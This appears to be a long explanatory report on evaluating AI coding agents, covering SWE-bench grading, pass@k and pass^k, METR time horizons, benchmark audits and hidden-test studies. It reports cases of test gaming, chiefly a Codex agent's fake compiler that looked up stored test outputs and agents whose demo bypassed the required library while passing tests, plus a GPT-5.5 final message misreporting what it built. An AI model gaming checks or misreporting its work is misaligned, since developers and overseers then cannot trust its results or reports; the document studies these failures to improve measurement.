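# Measuring the productivity and rule compliance of AI coding agents

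## What counts as work, a rule violation and a defect

An AI coding agent is a language model that works through software called a harness, which lets it read and edit files, run commands and repeat those steps until it stops or runs out of time. The harness (some papers write "scaffold" or "framework") also supplies the standing prompt and the permission checks. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent returns changed code, usually with a summary of what it did. Programmers supervised earlier assistants more closely. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) traces the change from GitHub Copilot, which began as an autocomplete tool whose suggestions a programmer checked almost at once, through chat-based editors such as Cursor, to agents such as Devin and OpenHands, which pursue a high-level objective while the developer does something else.

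Because nobody watches each step an agent takes, an evaluation has to measure both how much of the assigned work the agent finishes and how often it breaks a rule or delivers faulty code. An agent may finish a job in a way the developer had forbidden, or follow every rule and make no progress.

### One bug fix, four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a company keeps its invoicing program in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. The monthly export crashes whenever a month has no invoices. A developer asks an agent to fix the crash under four rules: it must edit only the `export/` directory, reproduce the bug first, add a test, and report what it ran. Developers put such rules in the request or in an instruction file in the repository, often named AGENTS.md.

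When the agent treats its work as finished, it opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a line of work) into another. Automated checks run on the proposal, reviewers comment on the diff (the lines added and removed), and somebody merges or rejects the change.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Suppose four teams, each with its own copy of the program, make the same request, and the runs go as follows.

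- In the clean run, the agent exports an empty month, sees the crash, changes two lines, adds a test for the empty month, runs all the tests and lists its commands.
- In the out-of-order run, the agent reads the code, guesses the cause correctly and writes the fix at once. It then adds the test, runs everything and lists its commands accurately. It never reproduced the crash, though its diff matches the clean run's line for line.
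- In the unfinished run, the agent reproduces the crash and writes a test that fails, as it should. Two attempted repairs do not work, time runs out, and the summary states plainly that the test still fails.
- In the flawed run, the agent follows all four rules and the tests pass. But its repair suppresses every error in the export routine, including errors that have nothing to do with empty months. If a later month contains a malformed invoice, the program will drop the rest of the file without a warning.

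| Run | Export test passes | Only `export/` edited | Bug reproduced first | Test added | Report accurate | Hidden defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Out-of-order | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes | no |
| Unfinished | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes | nothing merged |
| Flawed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |

A run counts as completed when its result passes the test or review that defines success. Here the teams test whether an empty month exports correctly and everything that worked before still works. Three of the runs pass, including the flawed one. That run would have counted as incomplete if the teams had also tested a malformed invoice, so completion depends on the choice of test.

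A violation is an action or omission that breaks a stated rule or exceeds what the user authorised, whether or not the code works. The out-of-order run contains one. The definition includes authorisation because no list of rules covers everything. If an agent found a database password and used it to fetch real customer invoices for its test, it would break none of the four written rules, but most developers would say it had gone beyond the request.

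Some apparent violations are the fault of the rule. Sharma separates instructions too vague to apply from clear instructions that an agent failed to follow, and an evaluator learns much about the agent only from the second kind. The invented rules "edit only this directory" and "add a test" would conflict if the project kept its tests outside `export/`, and a violation count would then attribute the developer's mistake to the agent. (The example assumes that the tests are inside `export/`.) For *ANCHOR*, a benchmark that attaches engineering rules to repository tasks, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had engineers audit a sample of the rules for this problem. The audit instructions class a rule as infeasible if, for example, it confines edits to a directory that excludes the relevant files.

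A defect is a fault in the delivered code, such as a bug, a regression (something that used to work and no longer does) or a security weakness. ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, defines a defect in its *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* as a flaw in a work product where it does not meet its requirements or specifications. Some requirements are unwritten, so finding defects takes some judgement about what the software is for. For example, nobody wrote down that the export must never lose invoices silently, but any reviewer would call that a requirement. ISTQB uses "failure" for the event in which a system does not perform a required function. The flawed run's defect enters the program when the code is merged, but the failure may come months later, or never if no malformed invoice arrives.

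Sloppy work counts as a rule violation only if a rule required better, and as a defect only if the code is wrong. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) describes research by Sahoo and colleagues on one form of sloppy work, the "lucky pass", in which a run succeeds despite blind retries, disordered steps or missing verification.

### What the final code can settle

The clean run and the out-of-order run end in identical code, so neither a test nor a reviewer who sees only the diff could tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires the trajectory, which *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) defines as the full record of a session: the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls, edits and commands, its attempts to check its work, the final response and the final state of the repository. The AgentLens benchmark scores the end result separately from compliance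 with instructions, and the compliance score does not depend on how good the result was.

Each of the four rules needs its own evidence:

- "Edit only `export/`" is mostly a matter for the diff, which lists every file that differs at the end. An agent that edited a shared file and then restored it would leave no trace there, only in the trajectory.
- "Reproduce the bug first" concerns order, and a diff has no order. ANCHOR treats such rules strictly: an agent that reaches the right end state by steps in the wrong order fails the check.
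- "Add a test" needs the diff to confirm that a test exists. An evaluator can run that test against the old code to see whether it would have caught the bug, but only the trajectory records whether the agent ever ran it.
- "Report what you ran" needs the agent's final message set beside its command log.

Sharma makes a similar distinction for instruction files in general. A checker must apply rules about commands and workflow while the agent runs, but it can apply rules about code style or program structure to the repository or the diff afterwards.

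A good report is easy to mistake for good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying a flight is booked, when the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A bad report can likewise be mistaken for bad work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately and successful work inaccurately. In the unfinished run, the agent followed its reporting rule because it disclosed the failing test in its summary.

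The trajectory is not always enough to identify a defect either. In the flawed run, it shows a diligent agent and passing tests. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software through successive stages, uses two sets of labels for this reason. Its process labels describe behaviour visible in the specifications, the trajectory and the agent's code, including the strongest check that the agent ran. Its diagnosis labels, which explain why a stage failed, also draw on tests that the agent never saw. Still, a trajectory can help a reviewer decide where to look for defects. If the log of the flawed run contained an unexpected error followed by an edit that suppressed all errors, a reviewer would have a reason to question a line that looks harmless in the diff. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* tests this idea by giving trajectories to a separate review agent.

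### Unit, denominator and detector

A rate needs a unit (the thing counted), a denominator (the total the count is divided by) and a detector (the test, script or person that decides whether a case counts). Published figures often leave at least one of these unclear, and changing any of them can change the rate a great deal.

The four runs contain exactly one broken rule. Suppose the agents issued 200 commands and edits between them, and the teams merged the three changes that passed. Then the one violation is:

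- 1 of 16 rule checks, or about 6%;
- 1 of 200 actions, or 0.5%;
- 1 of 4 runs, or 25%;
- 1 of 3 merged changes, or 33%.

All four figures are correct. The action-based figure is the easiest to lower without any improvement in behavior, since an agent can halve it by harmlessly reading another 200 files. It also measures omissions badly, because a test that the agent never wrote doesn't count as an action. Unless a source uses another denominator, "violation rate" here means the share of runs with at least one violation.

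Checks bring a choice of their own. A check-level rate pools all the individual checks, and here 15 of 16 pass, or 94%. A strict rate asks in what share of tasks every check passes, and here that is 3 of 4, or 75%. One of those three is the unfinished run, which kept every rule and fixed nothing. Zhu and colleagues warn that their own strict measure is not a rate of runs that both succeed and comply; in the example, only the clean run and the flawed run do both. (Joint rates of this kind, and gates, which are limits that an agent must meet before its other scores count, belong to the later discussion of combining the two measures.)

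A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. They can then count success by run or by task. If an agent succeeds in 75% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (1 − 0.25³) and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (0.75³). Anthropic calls these quantities pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. It recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same result every time.

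Anthropic sorts detectors into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle. A script that compares the edited paths with `export/` is nearly always right, but one that looks for a new file with "test" in its name will accept an empty file. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a run met a requirement. In ANCHOR, the judge receives a question, a condition for passing and an excerpt of the evidence, then returns pass or fail with a short reason. Judges can handle rules that no script captures, but they make errors that have to be measured against human decisions (see the section on rule-following benchmarks). People remain the usual reference, but they are slow and expensive.

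Each detector also has a threshold for what it counts as a violation, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the summary in the flawed run had added that the export now works for every month, when the agent had tried only an empty month and an ordinary one. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts a final report as unsupported only when the records contradict it, which they don't here. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records establish, so they would probably mark the same sentence as unfaithful. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) looks for something narrower, such as a claim that the tests pass when the run's command log contains no tests. By contrast, *HINTBench* (2026) tells its judge to label a whole run unsafe if any one of five kinds of constraint is broken, and to prefer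 "unsafe" when in doubt. Violation rates from detectors this different are not comparable, even when the agents and tasks are the same.

### Why a score belongs to a model and a harness together

Suppose two of the teams use the same model, but one harness blocks any write outside `export/` and the other allows it. The agent in the restrictive harness cannot break the directory rule, even if the model ignores it. Sharma's ContextCov blocks commands in the same way. It turns a project's instruction file into checks that intercept a forbidden command and return an explanation, so that the agent can try something else. An evaluator has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation. Either answer is defensible, because the attempt did no harm but would have done some in a harness that allowed it.

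Completion depends on the harness as well. The harness determines which tools the model has, how it sees their output, how often it may retry and what it still has in view late in a long task. The unfinished run might have succeeded with a longer time limit. Anthropic accordingly states that to evaluate an agent is to evaluate the harness and the model working together. (It uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the infrastructure that sets the tasks and grades them.)

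Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the software vendor Tessl go further in *Position* (2026). They argue that a leaderboard entry naming only a model doesn't fully specify what was measured, and that comparing two such entries compares two systems. They ask for every submission to include the model, the harness version, the environment and the dataset version. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) adds tool access, test access, retry policy, the conditions for resetting the repository and the format of the logs. Reporting these details seems right and takes little effort. A sentence such as "model M breaks rules in 10% of runs" is then shorthand for a result about a whole system, and the figure may not carry over to a team with a different setup.

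### The kinds of evidence

Gorinova and colleagues sort the signals about an agent's work partly by how long they take to arrive. Tests and type checks take seconds or minutes, review minutes to hours, and acceptance, reverts and incident reports days or weeks. They consider the slow signals the closest to the truth but hard to trace to any one change. No single kind of evidence covers completion, violations and defects together.

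| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Does the delivered code pass a fixed set of checks? |
| Held-out tests and expert review | Does code that passed also work on cases the agent never saw, and would a maintainer accept it? |
| Benchmarks of written rules | How often does an agent keep explicit rules that somebody listed in advance? |
| Experiments on authorisation | Does an agent exceed its permission when a task gives it the occasion? |
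| Records of working teams | What happens to output and defects when developers use agents in their ordinary work? |
| Incident reports | What harm have agents actually done, and by what sequence of steps? |

Incident reports can show that a kind of violation happens, but they rarely include the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate how often it happens.

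## Automated tests as a measure of completed work

The most widely used benchmarks for coding agents follow the design of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* takes real problems from open-source projects and grades each attempted fix with tests that the projects' developers wrote.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each task starts from a pull request that a project has merged. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 of these from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request on GitHub) and changed the project's test files. They then split each pull request into the developer's change to the program, known as the gold patch, and the change to the tests.

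Next they ran those test files before and after applying the gold patch. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, so it shows whether the issue is resolved. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and is used to detect regressions. They dropped pull requests with no fail-to-pass tests, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

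The grading of a run then goes like this:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the gold patch nor the tests that will grade it.
2. The agent edits the code, and the evaluator saves the edits as a patch.
3. The evaluator takes a fresh copy of the old repository, installs it, and adds first the developer's tests and then the agent's patch.
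4. The evaluator runs the test files that the original developer had edited.
5. The task counts as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A missing result counts as a failure.

The score is the share of tasks resolved. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of 51 old tests scores zero. In the invoicing example, the test for an empty month would be the fail-to-pass test, and the older export tests would be the pass-to-pass tests.

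Some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove them and released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified (Wang, Pradel and Liu, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025). These tasks cover a narrow range. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), Brand and Denain found that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can make small repairs to well-known Python code, but weaker evidence of any other ability.

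### Which regressions the tests catch

The pass-to-pass tests catch a regression only if a developer had already written a test for the broken behaviour and that test is in a file that SWE-bench runs. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, which excludes many existing tests. For example, an agent that broke the tax calculation while repairing the invoice export would still get full marks if the tax tests were in a file that the pull request did not edit.

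Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' tests on three agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8% of the patches failed. An evaluator can catch these failures by running the whole suite, which takes more computing time.

Behaviour that no developer tested is harder to check. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write new tests that pass under the gold patch and fail under the agent's patch, or the reverse. They found such a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so they inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they extrapolated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

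*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weak test from Django. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developer's fix converted the password to text first. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues generated stronger tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

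The 19.78% figure probably includes some good patches. Stronger tests can also reject valid alternatives, as Wu, Feng and colleagues warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that demanded details of the gold patch, but they relied on language models to do so. The 11% estimate rests on human judgement, though of only 77 patches, and it concerns older agents. Both results suggest that a noticeable share of "resolved" tasks contain faulty code. (Maintainers also turn down code that passes its tests, for reasons that the next section covers.)

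### One attempt or several

An agent that resolves a task once may fail it the next time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. An announced gain of two or three points may therefore be luck if each score comes from one run per task.

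The main score is usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Evaluators who repeat each task can also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced pass^k.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. With p = 80% and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% and pass^3 is 0.8³ = 51.2%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same agent at 99.2%, 80% or 51.2%, depending on the metric.

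pass@k suits a user who retries, provided that the user can recognise a good result. A developer who sees the export crash again will ask for another attempt, but one who receives the flawed run's patch has no reason to. pass^k suits unattended work, such as an agent that performs the same dependency update every night with nobody there to discard a bad attempt. Both formulas assume that every attempt starts afresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the condition explicit: earlier attempts must leave external state unchanged for later ones. If a failed attempt leaves a database half converted, the retry faces a different and probably harder task.

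Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, which changes the arithmetic a great deal. The agent has the same average success rate in each row below.

| How the 80% arises | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 80% | 96.8% | 60.8% |
| Four tasks in five always succeed, one in five never does | 80% | 80% | 80% |

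An evaluator therefore has to compute either measure for each task and then average the results, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. Putting the overall pass rate into the formula generally gives a different number. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 63.5% for the model Devstral-2 in one harness. If the agent had that chance of solving every task, pass@5 would be 99.4% and pass^5 would be 10.3%. The measured values were 76.2% and 49.1%, because the agent solved many tasks every time and failed many others every time.

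A high pass^k can mislead someone who gives the agent a queue of different tasks. In the bottom row of the table, pass^3 is 80%, but the agent has only a 51.2% chance of completing all three tasks when they are picked at random, because any of them may be one it always fails.

Agents with nearly equal pass@1 can differ sharply in consistency. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which covers auditing rather than coding, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash pass 29% and 28% of tasks on one attempt, but their pass^8 scores are 0% and 18%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, has a pass@1 of 69% and a pass^8 of 44%. Pass@k is less informative at large values of k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that it then approaches the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of passing, however small.

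Estimating pass^k and pass@k takes more than k runs of a task. The standard estimate of pass^k is the fraction of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, that is 56 of 120 sets, or 46.7%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 51.2%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is the fraction of sets that contain at least one success. Here it is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any set of three includes a success.

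### Time horizons

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one benchmark may represent more ability than 80% on another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, ranging from one-second choices to 30-hour projects, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or the researchers' estimate if there was no usable time.

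Agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%.

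β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, it is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the length doubles, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts its average at roughly 0.6. An agent with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours would have these predicted success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
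| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by 0.6, the change in log-odds per halving of task length, gives 2.3 halvings, or a factor of about five. Kwa and colleagues measured a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap is this large because the predicted success rate changes slowly with task length. Halving a task from two hours to one raises the rate by only 15 points.

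Somebody planning unattended work would want a 99% horizon, which on the same curve would be about 36 seconds. METR does not publish one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for new measurements, explains that estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could shift the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent runs, which is usually several times shorter. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With enough attempts, its pass@k on those tasks would approach two thirds and its pass^k one third.

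The human times also come from people who were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that on tasks from METR's own repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. A "two-hour" task may take somebody who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

The fitted curve can also differ from the raw results. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The model solved no tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the whole curve. Because the suite has few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimated horizon considerably.

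METR has since enlarged the suite. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new version in January, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. The newest agents have nearly outgrown this version too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. (The three horizons that METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol belong to the later discussion of how to report results.)

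### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The results appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

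- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of implementation that the issue never mentioned. One task imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer had invented. A correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One pull request had fixed three issues, and the task description included only the third.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

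Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks whose tests call functions that the gold patch creates, but the `get_annotation` task evidently passed both that filter and OpenAI's 2024 review.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that were difficult for o3, where one would expect flawed tests to be more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% error rate that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. An agent that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading agents had little room left for legitimate improvement.

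The audit also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included tasks or their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes.

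Unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but nobody knows by how much. Contamination helps most on the unfair tasks, where only a model that has seen the answer can guess the required name. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

That recommendation lasted about five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task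 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

This time, some tests were too strict, while others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Some prompts left out requirements or were misleading. Reviewers disagreed most about the weak tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

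If the agent review's counts are right, the top-scoring model passed some of the unfair tasks. A model that solved every sound task (72.6%) and every task with weak tests (4.1%) would score 76.7%, but the best score was 80.3%. The model must therefore have passed tasks with missing, misleading or needlessly specific requirements, amounting to at least 3.6% of the benchmark. Lucky guesses, familiarity with the projects' conventions or contamination could explain this. OpenAI had found milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro in February.

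OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people interpret them. But it published worked examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check, and in July it withdrew its own advice. The case against treating either score as a precise measure of ability seems strong.

### Benchmarks in use in 2026

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench, but Gorinova and colleagues describe Terminal-Bench as the de facto standard for reporting on frontier models. Each Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction in English, an isolated computer environment and hidden tests, and typically takes 1 to 20 minutes.

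| Measure | Dated result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2, 2023) | Historical |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (best score, February 2026) | OpenAI no longer reports it |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3% (best score, July 2026) | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| Terminal-Bench | 58.0% to 79.8% (Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses, 2026) | In wide use |
| METR time horizon | Unreliable above 16 hours (May 2026) | In use, near the limit of its tasks |

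All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026.

The Terminal-Bench range comes from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 79.8% in another called ForgeCode. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports a similar effect on that benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a plain terminal harness and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% in the plain harness and 50.7% in Codex.

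CAIS also found that an agent with a command line could sometimes look up the answer in the repository's stored history or on GitHub, so a passing test does not show whether the agent worked out the fix or copied it. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses before running its own tests, but warned that other copies of the benchmark might still let agents look up answers.

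## Held-out tests and expert review of code that passed

Evaluators estimate how much passing code is sound by running more tests that the agent never saw or by asking people who know the project whether they would accept the change. Both methods show that a large share of passing code falls short. Some of this code works, but reviewers reject it because it would be hard to maintain.

### A visible test suite and a hidden one

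SWE-bench hides its grading tests from the agent. But in ordinary work, an agent can usually run a project's tests and keep editing until they pass, so its code may satisfy the tests without meeting the specification. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far code that passes the tests can fall short of the specification in *SpecBench*.

In each of the 30 tasks, an agent must build a whole program. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, some skeleton code and a visible test suite, which it can run between edits. A hidden test suite then grades the result.

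The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests join two tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both suites on every task. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

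Three of the programs that they inspected by hand show what the number can mean.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with separately built features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

In the first case, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. The agent had written a real compiler earlier, but the software directing the search kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. The database contained no such trick, and its parts worked separately, but the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table.

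The gap needs to be read alongside the hidden score. A program that does nothing fails both suites and has a gap of zero.

Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests in most settings, so almost all the variation was in the hidden scores. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under each of three search methods. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. (The paper's abstract gives 28 points and leaves out that the trend concerns the worst runs.) Size predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21, because some small programs have features that interact awkwardly and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

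Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which seems a crude measure of programming ability. Giving agents more steps did not reliably help, and the worst cases often got worse as the search went on.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. That label fits the stored-answer compiler better than the database. By their own classification, deliberate exploits were rare, and most problems came from features that did not work together or from unhandled edge cases. When they added combined-feature tests to the visible suite, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do that work but had lacked the feedback. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points,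 and on several other tasks it hardly changed, probably because the agents could not build what the tests required. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate how much of a specification an agent has met, but weaker evidence about how often agents game tests.

### When the tests pass but the deliverable is missing

More tests of behaviour will not help if the agent put the code in the wrong place. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) set up a task at Microsoft in which this could happen. They asked GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework and deliver it as a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse.

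A suite of 222 browser tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. Browser tests can exercise a library only through a page that uses it, so these ran on a demo page. An agent could pass them by writing the sorting code directly into the demo and leaving the library unused or empty. The task instructions ruled this out by specifying reusable building blocks rather than one large demo.

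The 18 runs covered two models under three conditions, with three repetitions of each combination. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In another, it could run them but was warned to treat them as a development aid and not as the goal. In the third, it could run them but did not get the warning or some other guidance. Agents with access saw the name and result of each test but not its code.

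| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

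The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. It also delivered a working library.

Ma and colleagues filled in the last column by reading the code for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, and checking whether the demo called the library for each. They then disabled parts of the library and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, which means that code had not contributed to the score. Disabling the resizing code in a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

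All seven runs in which the demo bypassed the library disobeyed an explicit instruction but passed at least 221 tests. A completion rate based on the tests would count them as successes or near misses. The final messages did not help identify the violations. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had built the table's components, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

Access to the tests greatly improved the table's behaviour, and every run without access left at least 33 tests failing, so the experiment is not a reason to hide tests from agents. It covers one task and 18 runs, which is enough to show that the problem occurs but gives little evidence of how common it is, a question Ma and colleagues leave open. The warning may have helped Claude, but the two conditions with access differed in several instructions, so the experiment cannot isolate the warning's effect.

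### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A person who reads the code can notice an empty library, and can also object to things that no test covers. METR (2026) published a study in March in which four active maintainers, who decide what enters their projects, reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

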